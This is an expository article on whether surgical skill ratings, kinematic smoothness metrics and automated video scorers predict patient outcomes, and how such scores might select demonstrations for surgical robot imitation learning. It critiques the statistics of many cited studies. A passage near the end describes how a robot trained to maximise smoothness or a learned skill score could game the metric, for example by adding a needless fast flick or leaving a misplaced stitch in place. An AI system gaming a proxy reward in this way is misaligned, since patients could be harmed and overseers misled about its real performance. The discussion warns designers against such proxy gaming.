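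The choice of surgeons and videos was probably a less serious problem. Only 20 of the 63 surgeons who performed the operation in Michigan took part. In *Technical Skill and Surgical Outcomes*, an interview with Reames (2013), Birkmeyer called recruitment the hardest part of the work, because sending a video of oneself to be rated by peers is "threatening at multiple levels". The least confident surgeons may well have declined, and those who took part may have sent videos of their better operations. Both would narrow the spread of scores and make a link with outcomes harder to find. Relying on one video per surgeon has a similar effect. Averaging ten raters' scores reduces rating errors but not the variation between a surgeon's good and bad days, and that noise would usually weaken a real association rather than create a false one.

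### The same ratings, different operations and outcomes

In *Surgical Skill and Complication Rates after Bariatric Surgery*, a letter to the journal soon after publication, Dlouhy, Rao and colleagues (2014) argued that the result might not hold for other kinds of surgery, because surgeons perform the bypass in a fairly standard way, whereas approaches to other operations vary more.

The Michigan group also tested whether bypass ratings predicted outcomes in a closely related operation, sleeve gastrectomy, and the results supported the sceptics. In a sleeve gastrectomy, the surgeon reshapes the stomach into a narrow tube but, unlike in a bypass, makes no new connection to the intestine. *Surgical skill in bariatric surgery* (Varban, Greenberg and colleagues, 2016) compared 20 surgeons' bypass ratings with complications within 30 days of their sleeve operations. The complication rates were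 5.7% for the five highest-rated surgeons, 6.4% for the middle ten and 5.5% for the five lowest-rated. Reoperations, readmissions and emergency visits did not follow the ratings either, although the highest-rated surgeons were still faster. The Lincoln Daily News reported Varban's explanation that one operation needs more sewing skill and the other more dissection skill, so "each procedure needs to be evaluated separately".

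The sleeve result makes it less likely that better hospitals or healthier patients explain the bypass result, because those advantages should have helped the same surgeons' sleeve patients too. The top surgeons' sleeve patients did no better than the bottom surgeons', even though the top surgeons performed more than twice as many bariatric operations a year (240 against 105). The cause is more likely to be something specific to the bypass, perhaps the sewing. This argument isn't conclusive, because a good ward may matter less after an operation that goes wrong less often.

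Skill ratings also did not predict patients' outcomes after a year. Scally, Varban and colleagues (2016), in *Video Ratings of Surgical Skill and Late Outcomes of Bariatric Surgery*, followed 3,631 bypass patients of 20 rated surgeons. Patients of surgeons in the top quartile had lost 67.2% of their excess weight, compared with 68.5% for the bottom quartile. Sleep apnoea and high blood pressure resolved about equally often in both groups. Diabetes resolved more often in patients of the lowest-rated surgeons (78.8% against 72.8%).

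The diabetes result has a p-value of 0.01, the same as the 2013 study reported for deaths, but it was one of several comparisons and is probably not a reason to choose a lower-rated surgeon. The analysis also included only patients with one-year records, and those who dropped out may have fared differently. Still, it is plausible that a skill rating can predict how patients do in the first month but not whether the operation achieves its purpose. A leaking join harms the patient within days, whereas weight loss over a year depends on how the patient eats and on the new anatomy, which a slow surgeon can build as well as a quick one.

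For the next test, surgeons submitted videos of the sleeve operation itself. In *Evaluating the Effect of Surgical Skill on Outcomes for Laparoscopic Sleeve Gastrectomy* (Varban, Thumma and colleagues, 2019), peers rated unedited recordings from 25 surgeons, whose scores ranged from 2.73 to 4.60. The ratings did not correlate significantly with overall complication rates. The coefficient was 0.21, and with 25 surgeons the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.20 to 0.56. Taken at face value, this makes it unlikely that higher-rated surgeons have a strong tendency toward fewer complications.

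The ratings did appear to predict some specific complications. Patients of top-quartile surgeons had fewer obstructions (0.13% against 0.3%), haemorrhages (0.85% against 1.27%) and reoperations (0.24% against 0.92%) than patients of bottom-quartile surgeons. But the study examined about a dozen outcomes. If ratings had no connection with any of 12 independent outcomes, there would still be a 46% chance that at least one reached the usual significance threshold of 0.05. A common and strict correction is to divide the threshold by 12. The difference in reoperations remains significant after this correction, but the difference in haemorrhages narrowly misses the new threshold and the difference in obstructions misses it by more.

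The top and bottom surgeons also chose different techniques. Five-sixths of the top group reinforced the line of staples along the stomach and checked their work with an endoscope during the operation, and nobody in the bottom group did either. Reinforcement might reduce bleeding regardless of the surgeon's skill, so technique could explain part of the apparent effect of skill. A poorly rated surgeon could adopt the technique immediately, and a robot could add it as a step in its plan without learning finer movements.

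Surgeons' self-ratings were a poor substitute for peer ratings. In Varban, Thumma and colleagues' *Evaluating the Impact of Surgeon Self-Awareness by Comparing Self vs Peer Ratings* (2020), 25 surgeons rated their own sleeve videos, and the team divided each self-rating by the peers' rating. The six surgeons with the highest ratios rated themselves, on average, 58% higher than their peers did. Peers gave this group an average of 2.98 and gave the six with the lowest ratios 3.79. These averages imply that the first group rated itself about 4.7 and the second about 3.6, so self-ratings would have put the two groups in the wrong order. The team chose the groups for this mismatch, so the reversal is weak evidence about surgeons in general, but it is a reason for caution about letting demonstrators grade their own recordings.

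Both groups had similar complication rates after sleeve operations. After bypasses, the surgeons who overrated themselves had more leaks (0.65% against 0.27%). The two groups had similar experience, so caseload is a less likely explanation here than in 2013. It is odd that ratings of a sleeve video were more closely linked to outcomes for bypass patients than for sleeve patients, and this fits poorly with the 2016 finding that skill did not carry over. Perhaps differences in skill are less likely to affect complications in sleeve operations. Leaks are also so rare that the difference may be due to chance.

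### Colons and kidneys

*Video-based tools for surgical quality assessment of technical skills in laparoscopic procedures* (Grüter, Van Lieshout and colleagues, 2023) reviewed twelve outcome studies, including one from Illinois that applied the Michigan design to colectomy, the removal of part of the colon. Seventeen surgeons each submitted a video. Patients of surgeons in the top quartile of skill ratings had complications in 15.5% of cases, compared with 20.6% for the bottom quartile. They also had lower rates of reoperation (4.7% against 7.2%) and of death or serious illness (15.9% against 21.4%).

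The Illinois team also separated complications that technique could plausibly cause, such as bleeding and reopened wounds, from those it should not affect. Scores had a correlation of −0.51 with the first group and −0.20 with the second. This is a sensible way to check whether ratings merely reflect the quality of the hospital, but with 17 surgeons the two correlations are not clearly different. Unlike in the Michigan sleeve study, higher scores also went with fewer complications across all the surgeons' operations, but more than a third of those operations were colectomies.

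The result for the bottom quartile is weak because the registry held only 26 colectomies by the four surgeons in that quartile, against 642 by the five in the top quartile. A fifth of 26 is about five patients, so the figure of 20.6% depends heavily on the statistical model, which pulls the rates of surgeons with few cases towards the average. Caseload is also a stronger alternative explanation here than it was in Michigan.

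The ratings accounted for about 26% of the variation between surgeons in complication rates. If scores and complication rates both follow bell curves, the higher-rated of two surgeons will have the lower complication rate about two times in three. Ratings this accurate can help someone assemble a large set of demonstrations, because errors in individual choices partly cancel. They are a weak basis for decisions about one person's career, such as the recertification and hospital credentialing that Medical Xpress (2013) suggested as uses for the Michigan method.

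In colon cancer, unlike weight loss, a surgeon's skill may affect patients for years. Reuters Health reported on a study of 609 patients of 15 surgeons from the same Illinois network. Patients of highly skilled surgeons had a 70% lower risk of dying over five years, according to Becker's ASC's *Surgeon skill increases colon cancer survival rates, study says*. The researchers suspected that those surgeons removed more of the lymph nodes containing cancer. This is plausible because cancer left behind can kill years after surgery. But technique alone is less likely to explain such a large effect, since the 15 surgeons also differ in their hospitals, their patients and the care after surgery.

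A separate network of urologists in Michigan studied operations that remove a kidney tumour and spare the rest of the kidney. For *Surgeon Skill and Perioperative Outcomes in Robot-Assisted Partial Nephrectomy* (2024), Wang, Wilder and colleagues cut 28 videos into 127 clips of separate steps, and at least three surgeons rated each clip. The outcome analysis covered ten surgeons, whose overall scores ranged from 3.5 to 4.7. The team adjusted for age, sex, other illnesses, and the tumour's size, type and position. A skill score one point higher was associated with lower rates of cancer at the cut edge (by 8.2 percentage points), readmission (5.7) and long hospital stays (6.8).

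The reported estimate is too precise for a study of ten surgeons. The confidence interval for cancer at the cut edge runs from 7.2 to 9.2 points. If each surgeon counted as one data point, an interval that narrow would require a correlation of about 0.99 between rating and outcome, which is hard to believe when each surgeon's outcome rate is based on an average of 57 patients. The analysis probably treated patients of the same surgeon as independent, which makes confidence intervals too narrow.

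Surgeons with higher skill ratings did worse on one outcome. Surgeons must clamp the kidney's blood supply while they cut, and long clamping can damage the kidney. Each extra point of skill was associated with a 9.4-point higher rate of clamping for more than 30 minutes. The team suggests that the best surgeons receive the hardest referrals. If so, the adjustment for difficulty was incomplete, and the score for tumour complexity was in fact missing for 181 of the 569 patients. Another possible explanation is that some highly rated surgeons accept a longer clamp time in exchange for a cleaner cut and a more secure repair. In that case, the raters were favouring the quality of the cut and repair over a short clamp time, and a learner trained on the surgeons they rated highly would learn the same preference.

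### What the pooled results leave out

Reviews of this literature are more positive than the Michigan series alone. *Association between Surgical Technical Skills and Clinical Outcomes* (Woods, Liberman and colleagues, 2023) combined seven studies with 151 surgeons and 17,932 procedures. The odds of reoperation for patients of top-quartile surgeons were 0.44 times those for patients of bottom-quartile surgeons (confidence interval 0.23 to 0.83). For a composite of any poor outcome, the odds ratio was 0.37. The odds of death, leaks, infections and readmission were also lower for patients of top-quartile surgeons, but these differences were not statistically significant.

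More than half of the procedures in that total are the bypasses from the original 2013 study. The seven studies don't include Scally and colleagues' null result on weight loss or the failure of bypass ratings to predict sleeve complications, so when Woods and colleagues say that no study linked higher skill to worse outcomes, they leave out the diabetes finding. Some of the intervals also warrant caution. The interval for haemorrhage, pooled from two studies, is 0.65 to 0.68. Bleeding is much too rare for such precision, and the interval is narrow mainly because the two estimates happened to be nearly identical.

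Grüter and colleagues count 11 of their 12 outcome studies as positive. They call a study positive if any of its outcomes reached significance, which is an easy standard to meet for studies that tested ten or more. Birkmeyer, Scally and Varban led five of the 12, so there are fewer than 12 independent tests. One of the positive studies is the self-rating study. The review describes its groups as the highest and lowest quartiles of skill, but Varban and colleagues formed them by the ratio of self-rating to peer rating.

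The review reports a study of sleeve surgery by 30 surgeons on 6,915 patients. Higher ratings on most steps went with less bleeding, but higher ratings on three of the five steps went with more leaks, for example 0.16% against 0.05%. Even at the higher rate, all the patients together would have had only about 11 leaks. But anyone who uses rare complications to support the ratings must also count these leaks against them.

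### Rating the surgeon or rating the recording

The main Michigan studies use one video to represent a surgeon's whole practice. A robot's designers usually have many recordings, some by the same person, and want to know which ones to use. Studies that rate the video of an operation and then follow that patient are more relevant to this choice.

Such studies tend to be small. In one that Grüter and colleagues describe, 61 patients had part or all of the stomach removed by keyhole surgery. Operations with an OSATS score of 29 or less out of 35 had 6.49 times the odds of a major complication (confidence interval 1.60 to 26.34). If 10% of the higher-scoring operations led to a major complication, that estimate implies about 42% for the others, with an interval from 15% to 75%. Three surgeons performed all the operations and one rater scored them. In a larger study of 176 rectal cancer operations,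 complications followed 23.3% of those scored in the top quartile, 55.3% of those in the middle half and 50% of those in the bottom quartile. Complications were therefore less common after high-scoring operations, but low-scoring operations did no worse than middling ones.

The UK's national training programme for keyhole colorectal surgery provides a rare test of a pass mark. Its 85 surgeons each submitted two videos. Surgeons who scored at least 2.7 had complications in 8.7% of patients, compared with 25% for those who scored lower. No other outcome study in either review covers as many surgeons, and the comparison is close to the decision a trainer or a robot's designers would make about which surgeons to accept.

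When raters score the patient's own operation, dense scar tissue or an awkwardly placed tumour can make a good surgeon look hesitant and also cause complications, even if neither effect causes the other. The Michigan design is less exposed to this problem because the patient in the video is only one of hundreds whose outcomes are counted. Because difficult cases can lower scores, a learner that kept only highly scored recordings might be left with the easy patients and have little to copy when an operation gets difficult.

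The newest test of this kind did not find that skill ratings predicted outcomes. Favazza, Rubinov and colleagues (2026), in *Manual Video-Based Skill Assessment Does Not Predict Postoperative Outcomes*, examined 164 robotic operations on the stomach, oesophagus, liver and pancreas. At least two blinded experts rated each video on a 5-to-25 scale for robotic surgery. Half of the patients had a complication, so the study had plenty of events to analyse. Each extra point was associated with 1.218 times the odds of a complication, but the interval from 0.807 to 1.836 includes both a useful reduction in the odds and a considerable increase.

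Two features of the study made a link hard to find. The scores barely varied, with an average of 19.9 and a standard deviation of 0.86, so there was little difference in skill to predict outcomes from. The analysis also held operating time constant, and each extra hour predicted about 52% higher odds of a complication. If unskilled surgeons cause complications partly by taking longer, holding time constant hides that part of the effect. But long operations are often difficult ones, which is a good reason to adjust for time. The result is weak evidence against ratings in general. It is a bigger concern for anyone who hopes to rank recordings from uniformly good surgeons, because their scores will cluster in the same way.

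### What an outcome-linked metric has to show

"Validated against outcomes" can describe anything from the UK pass mark to a single significant result out of twelve. A claim that a skill metric is linked to patients' outcomes should be specific on five points.

1. *The operation.* Evidence from the bypass did not carry over to the sleeve, although the same surgeons perform both on similar patients. A score from one operation needs its own test before anyone uses it for another.
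2. *The outcome.* Researchers should name it before they look at the data, and it should be something that technique can affect. A second outcome that technique should not affect, as in Illinois, helps to show whether the score is really measuring the hospital.
3. *The number of surgeons.* Thousands of patients do not make up for a handful of surgeons. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5 between ratings and complication rates, a study needs about 29 surgeons. For a correlation of 0.3 it needs about 85. The Michigan studies had between 10 and 25.
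4. *The adjustment.* At a minimum, it should cover how sick the patients were and how difficult their operations were. Caseload and hospital deserve a separate analysis, with results shown both with and without them, since nobody knows in advance whether they are rivals to skill or the source of it.
5. *Replication.* A second group of surgeons, preferably outside the network that developed the score, should show the same relationship with the same outcome. It should also involve patients treated after the rating. The Illinois outcomes came mostly from before the surgeons joined the study, and the heart-surgery project that Likosky and colleagues planned, with 36 surgeons at six hospitals, would likewise compare ratings with adverse events from the previous two years. Such data can show an association but do not test a forecast.

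By these standards, the first result linking peer ratings of gastric bypass to early complications is strong, but it still needs to be repeated independently. Studies in Illinois and the UK both support using ratings of colectomy to predict outcomes, though they used different scales. For sleeve gastrectomy, the evidence does not support using a rating to predict complications overall.

Even a metric that met all five conditions would only show that highly rated surgeons have healthier patients. Testing whether their way of moving is the cause would take an experiment, such as coaching some surgeons and not others, then checking whether complications fall as ratings rise. Birkmeyer told Reames in 2013 that his colleagues were exploring large-scale coaching, and that it remained to be seen whether any practical programme could improve surgeons already in practice.

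## Measuring skill from instrument motion and video

In the original Michigan study, at least ten surgeons rated every video. That is practical for 20 videos but not for the thousands of recordings that might be used to train a robot. Surgical robots offered a way to score skill with less work, using recorded motion. With the da Vinci, the most widely used system, the surgeon moves two hand controllers at a console and the robot reproduces the movements with instruments inside the patient. Its computer has to track every controller and instrument to do this, so it can record their motion without extra sensors.

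The most widely used recordings contain 76 values, sampled 30 times a second. Two controllers and two instruments contribute 19 each: three for position, nine for orientation, three for velocity, three for rotation speed and one for how far the gripper is open. Three minutes of suturing produces about 410,000 values. A kinematic metric reduces them to a single number that is supposed to reflect skill.

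### From path length to smoothness

Four kinematic metrics appear most often. In their formulas, p is the position of the instrument tip, T is the duration of the task, and v is the highest speed reached.

| Metric | Formula | What it is supposed to capture |
|---|---|---|
| Completion time | T | Efficiency, with few pauses or repeated attempts |
| Path length | Σ ‖pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁‖, the sum of the distances between successive positions | Economy of movement |
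| Jerk | j = d³p/dt³, the rate at which acceleration changes | Tremor, hesitation and sudden corrections |
| Log dimensionless jerk | −ln[(T³/v²) · ∫ j² dt] | Smoothness, whatever the size and speed of the movement |

Completion time doesn't measure quality, because a surgeon can finish quickly by being rough. Path length doesn't measure rotation, yet surgeons learn to rotate the wrist so that a curved needle enters at a right angle and follows its own arc. In *Instrument Orientation-Based Metrics for Surgical Skill Evaluation* (Sharon, Lendvay and Nisky, 2017), six experienced robotic surgeons and nine engineering students each drove a needle through artificial tissue 80 times with a robot and 80 times by hand. Completion time and the speed at which the instrument turned both separated the two groups, but path length did so only in part of the experiment.

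Moving an instrument along the same path twice as fast produces eight times the jerk, so raw jerk penalises anyone who works quickly. Log dimensionless jerk corrects for this by multiplying by the cube of the duration and dividing by the square of the peak speed, which cancels all the units. More negative scores mean jerkier movement. Movement scientists treat a "minimum-jerk" reach, which speeds up and slows down evenly and only once, as ideal. It scores about −5.3 whether it covers a millimetre in ten seconds or ten centimetres in one.

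The correction works for a single movement but not for a whole task. If a surgeon makes n of these ideal movements in a row, the formula gives −5.3 − 4 ln n, which is −14.5 for ten movements and −23.7 for a hundred, even though all the movements are equally smooth. Scores are therefore comparable only between performances with roughly the same number of movements.

Rodriguez, Mazza and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source Robotics Research Platform for Autonomous Laparoscopic Surgery*, used the metric to check a new robot on a bowel-grasping task. The robot scored about −20 on a model abdomen and on tissue removed from the body (ex vivo), and −22 in live pigs. Knot-tying recordings from a da Vinci scored about −27. The team says it did not mean to compare the two machines, because the tasks differ. That caution is justified, because the difference in tasks alone would explain the gap if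 tying a knot takes about six times as many movements as grasping bowel.

### Recognising the skill or the surgeon

The knot-tying recordings came from JIGSAWS (the JHU-ISI Gesture and Skill Assessment Working Set), a public dataset used in much of the research on automated scoring. Eight surgeons used a da Vinci robot to suture, pass needles and tie knots on a bench model, doing each task up to five times. The dataset has 39 usable trials of suturing, 36 of knot tying and 28 of needle passing.

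JIGSAWS has two kinds of skill label. The first is based on the surgeon's experience with the robot. Novices had under 10 hours, experts had over 100, and intermediates were in between. All of a surgeon's trials get the same label, even if some went better than others. For the second, a cardiac surgeon gave each trial six scores from 1 to 5, using a modified version of OSATS. These scores can vary between trials, but they reflect one judge's standards.

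Researchers test programs on JIGSAWS in two ways. In a held-out-trial test, the program trains on four of each surgeon's five attempts and grades the fifth. In a held-out-surgeon test, it trains on seven surgeons and grades the eighth. Results are usually worse on the second test. In *Machine Learning Approach for Skill Evaluation in Robotic-Assisted Surgery*, Fard, Ameri and colleagues (2016) classified suturing trials as expert or novice from six movement features, including time, path length and smoothness. Accuracy was about 86% on held-out trials and 72% on held-out surgeons.

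Video classifiers later achieved near-perfect or perfect accuracy on the easier test. Funke, Mees and colleagues (2019), in *Video-based surgical skill assessment using 3D convolutional neural networks*, reported accuracies of 95 to 100% on held-out trials. Rezaei, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *Video-based Surgical Skill Assessment*, tried twelve versions of a classifier, all of which scored 100% on all three tasks.

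Rezaei and colleagues explain that a perfect score on a held-out-trial test means little because every surgeon in the test also appears in the training data with the same experience label. A program can therefore learn to recognise each surgeon by handling habits or tempo and assign the matching label, without learning what good suturing looks like. For this reason, *Gesture Recognition in Robotic Surgery* (2021), a review, calls the held-out-surgeon test the gold standard.

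On that test, the twelve versions scored between 75.0% and 97.3%. Nine of them scored exactly 75.0% or 87.5% on every task, which is six or seven out of eight. This suggests that the program gave all of a person's trials the same grade and got one or two people entirely wrong. If so, the real sample is eight people rather than a hundred trials, and seven correct out of eight is compatible with a true accuracy of 47% to nearly 100%. The paper's headline figure of 96.9% is probably somewhat too high, because it comes from the best of the twelve versions.

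Funke and colleagues doubt that held-out-surgeon tests on JIGSAWS mean much for programs of this kind, because the dataset has only two experts and two intermediates. When one expert is held out, the program has to learn what expertise looks like from the other. Their own program classified most of the novices' knot-tying correctly but did poorly on the intermediates' and experts'.

The choice of test also affects which model looks best. Hu, Ranne and colleagues (2026), in *Model selection and real-time skill assessment for suturing in robotic surgery*, trained seven models to predict the cardiac surgeon's scores. The models that used video had correlations with those scores above 0.8 on held-out trials, but only above 0.6 on held-out surgeons. The model that ranked first on held-out trials ranked sixth on held-out surgeons.

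For imitation learning, the held-out-surgeon test matters most when new demonstrators join, because a program that only recognises individual surgeons cannot grade a surgeon who was not in its training data. It also cannot help choose among one surgeon's recordings, because it will give a careless attempt the same grade as a careful one.

### When experts move with more jerk

In real operations, less jerk may not mean more skill. Gillani, Rupji and colleagues (2024), in *Differences in Objective Performance Indicators Between Expert, Intermediate and Novice Surgeons*, analysed 25 robotic right colectomies, which remove the right side of the colon. They examined the steps in which the surgeon frees the bowel from its surroundings. In all of them, the experts' camera and both main instrument arms moved with more acceleration and jerk than the novices' did, so keeping only the recordings with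 the least jerk would have favoured the novices.

Speed could explain much of this. In one step, the experts' dominant arm moved at a median of 0.10 metres per second and the novices' at 0.07. Following the same path 1.4 times as fast produces nearly three times the jerk. The colectomy result is therefore strong evidence against using raw jerk to measure skill, but weaker evidence against log dimensionless jerk, which corrects for speed and which the study did not report.

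The study also had only two experts, two intermediates and seven novices. If experts and novices did not differ in speed, the two experts would be the fastest of the nine experts and novices by chance one time in 36, or about 3%. The reported p-value for arm speed is below 0.001, so the analysis must have counted operations or steps by the same surgeon as separate evidence. The difference in speed may only reflect a fast style that these two experts happen to share.

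Following one surgeon over time avoids comparing different people. *Early learning curve changes in objective performance indicators during robotic cholecystectomy* (Liu, Shields and colleagues, 2025) tracked a surgeon who had removed over 1,000 gallbladders by conventional keyhole surgery and was switching to the robot. Over 33 operations, the surgeon's camera movements became faster and smoother, with more acceleration, in several steps of the procedure. The dissecting arm's acceleration also increased in the step where the surgeon clipped and cut the cystic duct. This fits the idea that speed and smoothness can improve together. But the team tested hundreds of measures across seven steps, so dozens of results would look significant by chance. Employees of Intuitive Surgical, which makes the da Vinci robot, co-wrote both this study and the colectomy study.

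Smoothness also changes with the difficulty of the case. Tindal, Ballo and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying surgical complexity*, examined 54 robotic gallbladder operations and labelled one difficult if a key step took much longer than that surgeon's average. During the dissection around the cystic duct, the dissecting arm's log dimensionless jerk was −38.0 in difficult cases and −36.5 in the rest. The cases labelled difficult also had more inflamed gallbladders, so they probably were harder.

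However, part of that drop may come from how the score is calculated. If the score follows the formula given earlier, a dissection with 45% more movements would lose 1.5 points even if each movement were just as smooth. The team defined difficult cases by their length, so those cases probably involved more movements. Either way, choosing the smoothest recordings would favour easy cases, just as choosing by human ratings can.

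### Scoring the video instead

Motion data also leave out what happens to the tissue. Hu and colleagues show a JIGSAWS trial in which the tissue visibly tears as the surgeon pulls the needle out. The instrument could follow a smooth path even as the tissue tears. Video can show the tear, and video is available from ordinary keyhole surgery as well as robotic surgery.

The best-known video scorer is SAIS (surgical AI system). Kiyasseh, Ma and colleagues trained it at the University of Southern California and described it in *A vision transformer for decoding surgeon activity from surgical videos* (2023). It grades short clips of surgeons reconnecting the bladder to the urethra after removing the prostate. One network converts each video frame, and a map of the motion between frames, into a list of numbers. A second network weighs the frames against one another and combines them into a summary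 of the clip. SAIS then compares the summary with two learned reference points, one for high skill and one for low, and gives the clip the grade of the nearer one.

Trained raters supplied the labels for SAIS. For needle handling, a high grade meant that the surgeon seldom had to adjust their grip. For needle driving, it meant a smooth path with few adjustments, so SAIS learned to grade smoother driving higher. When raters disagreed, the team kept the lowest grade, assuming that the strictest rater had noticed a real fault. This rule lets a single strict or mistaken rater decide the label.

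SAIS was tested more rigorously than most JIGSAWS programs. Its accuracy was the chance that it would score a random high-skill clip above a random low-skill one, where 0.5 is guessing. It reached 0.85 for needle handling and 0.82 for needle driving on new videos from the training hospital, which may have included surgeons whose other operations it had trained on. At two other hospitals, where all the surgeons were new to it, its accuracy ranged from 0.72 to 0.88, which is good evidence that it learned something besides who was operating.

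### Do automated scores predict recovery?

Kiyasseh and colleagues also checked whether patients regained urinary continence within three months of prostate surgery. After adjustment for the patient's age and the surgeon's caseload, a high needle-driving score was associated with 1.31 times the odds of recovery (confidence interval 1.08 to 1.58). They treated each clip as a separate observation and assigned it the outcome of the operation it came from.

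Each operation has only one recovery outcome, however many clips it supplies. The training hospital's data contained 530 needle-driving clips from 78 operations, or about seven per operation. Several clips from one operation give more information about how the surgeon drove the needle, but they all share the same patient outcome. Treating them as independent outcomes makes the confidence interval too narrow.

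When the team averaged the scores within each operation, the odds ratio rose to 1.89, but the interval widened to between 0.95 and 3.76. If half of patients recovered after a low-scoring operation, this estimate would imply that about 65% recovered after a high-scoring one, with a range from 49% to 79%, so the data are compatible with a large benefit or none. The evidence became weaker, although the paper describes the relationship as "further strengthened". The odds ratio rose partly because it now compares an operation in which every clip scores badly with one in which every clip scores well, a bigger difference than between two single clips.

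Even the wider interval may be too narrow, because only 19 surgeons performed the 78 operations and the analysis did not group patients by surgeon. The analysis also did not adjust for the extent of the cancer or how much nerve tissue beside the prostate the surgeon could save. The team calls the finding preliminary.

More recent studies do not settle whether these metrics predict patient outcomes. The JIGSAWS studies by Rezaei and colleagues and Hu and colleagues compared automated scores with experience or a judge's ratings, and Tindal and colleagues compared smoothness with difficulty. Liu and colleagues did record patient outcomes. The surgeon's camera work changed over the 33 operations, but the lengths of operations and hospital stays did not measurably change. Only two patients returned to hospital, far too few to test whether any metric predicts harm. The case-level continence result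 is therefore the strongest outcome test among these studies, but it could still be due to chance.

A score that is accurate on average may still be unfair to some surgeons. Kiyasseh and colleagues raised the possibility that SAIS disadvantages some groups, such as novices. Their companion paper, *Human visual explanations mitigate bias in AI-based assessment of surgeon skills* (2023), found that SAIS underrated and overrated surgeons at different rates in different groups. Training the system to identify the frames that human experts considered important reduced both kinds of error.

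Wan and colleagues used a similar remedy in cataract surgery. Without guidance, their network sometimes focused on a corner of the image with no instrument in it. Training it to focus on the instrument tips improved its results on a separate set of videos. In imitation learning, a biased score could exclude one group's techniques from the training data entirely, and people watching the finished robot would not notice the omission.

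### Smoothness as a training target

Smoothness can indicate skill because practised surgeons hesitate less and make fewer corrections. But a robot trained to maximise smoothness can raise its score without acquiring the judgement that makes a surgeon's movements smooth. Proxies, which are measures that stand in for something harder to measure, generally have this problem.

A surgeon can improve each kinematic metric without operating more skillfully. The shortest path between two points may run through an artery, and an instrument that never moves has a path length of zero. Making the same movement at half speed cuts raw jerk to an eighth.

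Slowing down does not improve a log dimensionless jerk score, but adding an unnecessary fast movement can. A task of 100 equal, ideally smooth movements scores −23.7. Adding one flick that covers the same distance as each of the other movements in half the time improves the score to −22.6, because the flick doubles the peak speed and the formula divides by the square of that speed. The 1.1-point gain is most of the difference that Tindal and colleagues found between difficult and ordinary dissections.

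A learned score such as SAIS is harder to exploit with a formula, but it learns the shortcuts in its labels. In one clip that SAIS correctly graded as low-skill, the surgeon drives the needle in, adjusts it, pulls it out and drives it again. If the first path was wrong, pulling the needle out was the right decision. A robot rewarded for high SAIS scores could learn to leave a badly placed stitch where it is. It should instead learn to place the needle correctly the first time, but the score on needle driving alone does not ensure this.

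Smoothness may also come from the machine instead of the policy. The controller that Rodriguez and colleagues built converts every command into a smooth curve and limits its jerk, so even clumsy commands look fairly smooth. Their analysis also used only five positions per second, which cannot capture vibrations faster than 2.5 cycles per second, and hand tremor is usually several times faster. One robot trained for gallbladder surgery moved more smoothly than a surgeon, but this may be due to its motor control, and a robot that moves smoothly could still cut in the wrong place.

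Using a proxy for quality, such as smoothness, to choose recordings is less risky than training a robot to maximise it. Suppose smoothness and quality have a correlation of 0.5 across a set of demonstrations, and both follow bell curves. Recordings two standard deviations smoother than average will then be, on average, one standard deviation better in quality. Filtering for smoothness therefore raises the average quality, and every recording selected still shows something a surgeon did. The filter should compare recordings of similar difficulty, or it will mostly select easy cases. A robot that maximises smoothness through trial and error can move in ways no surgeon has, and nobody has measured whether the correlation holds for those movements.

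Smoothness is safer as a limit or a warning than as a goal. A cap on jerk, like the one in Rodriguez and colleagues' controller, prevents violent movements without rewarding the robot for moving ever more smoothly. Tindal and colleagues suggest that a drop in smoothness could show when a surgeon needs help. Such a drop could also prompt a robot to stop and hand over to a person. However designers use smoothness, they need to judge the robot on something it was not trained to improve, such as torn tissue, misplaced stitches or leaks.

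## Robot training data from operators of unequal skill

A skill score helps an imitation learner only if training on the higher-scored demonstrations makes the robot perform better. Robotics researchers can test this directly on simple tasks, such as putting a nut on a peg, because a simulated robot can make thousands of attempts without hurting anyone.

### One good operator or six mixed ones

Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, tested training data from operators of unequal skill with a benchmark called robomimic. People recorded the demonstrations by remotely steering simulated robot arms. For one data set, a single experienced operator gave 200 demonstrations of each task. For the other, six operators each gave 50 per task. Based on the operators' experience, the team graded two as "better", two as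 "okay" and two as "worse".

The table shows the trained robots' success rates in per cent. Plain behavioural cloning chooses each action from the current situation alone. BC-RNN adds memory with a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from recent moments.

| Task | Plain, one operator | Plain, six operators | With memory, one operator | With memory, six operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
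| Lift a cube | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Move a can to a bin | 95.3 | 86.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Put a square nut on a peg | 78.7 | 52.7 | 84.0 | 78.0 |
| Pass a hammer between two arms | 17.3 | 11.3 | 71.3 | 65.3 |

The six operators' data never gave a better result than one operator's, although they contained 100 more demonstrations. On the nut task, pooling lowered the success rate of plain cloning by 26 percentage points and that of the version with memory by 6. The drop could be much larger when the robot worked from camera images instead of exact object positions. On the hammer task with camera images, the success rate of the version with memory fell from 72% with one operator's data to 42% with six operators'.

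All these success rates are probably too high, because the team tested each policy about 40 times during training, with 50 attempts per test, and reported the best result. If a policy's true success rate stayed at 70% throughout, the best of 40 such tests would average about 83%. This bias affects every method, so comparisons between methods are more trustworthy than the rates themselves.

The six operators differ from the single operator in style as well as skill, so the first table can't show which difference caused the drop in performance. Mandlekar and colleagues therefore also trained on parts of the pooled data. These are the results for the nut task.

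| Training data | Demonstrations | Plain | With memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | 100 | 22.0 | 39.3 |
| Okay | 100 | 27.3 | 45.3 |
| Better | 100 | 58.7 | 66.0 |
| Worse and okay | 200 | 28.7 | 55.3 |
| Worse and better | 200 | 46.7 | 73.3 |
| Okay and better | 200 | 56.7 | 74.0 |
| One experienced operator | 200 | 78.7 | 84.0 |

Robots trained on demonstrations from operators with better grades performed better, with both learners, on this task and on the can task. Few surgical ratings have been tested this way. But with only two operators per grade, one unusual person could have produced much of the difference.

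Adding the worst demonstrations to the best ones lowered plain cloning's success rate by 12 points but raised that of BC-RNN, the version with memory, by about 7. The harm from a bad demonstration therefore depends on whether the learner can use what is good in it, such as how to approach the nut from an unusual position, without mixing its faults into everything else it learns. Memory may help by letting the robot continue in the style it has begun. BC-RNN also represents several possible actions at once, which helps it avoid averaging two good routes into one that hits the vessel. Replacing this with a single prediction reduced success on the hammer task with pooled data by 58% of its previous value.

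Labelling the failed recordings did not solve the problem. For one data set, an operator recorded a success and a deliberate failure from each of 100 starting positions. Batch-constrained Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that works from recordings with success labels, succeeded 44.7% of the time, compared with 70% for BC-RNN, which ignored the labels.

### Estimating skill without a judge

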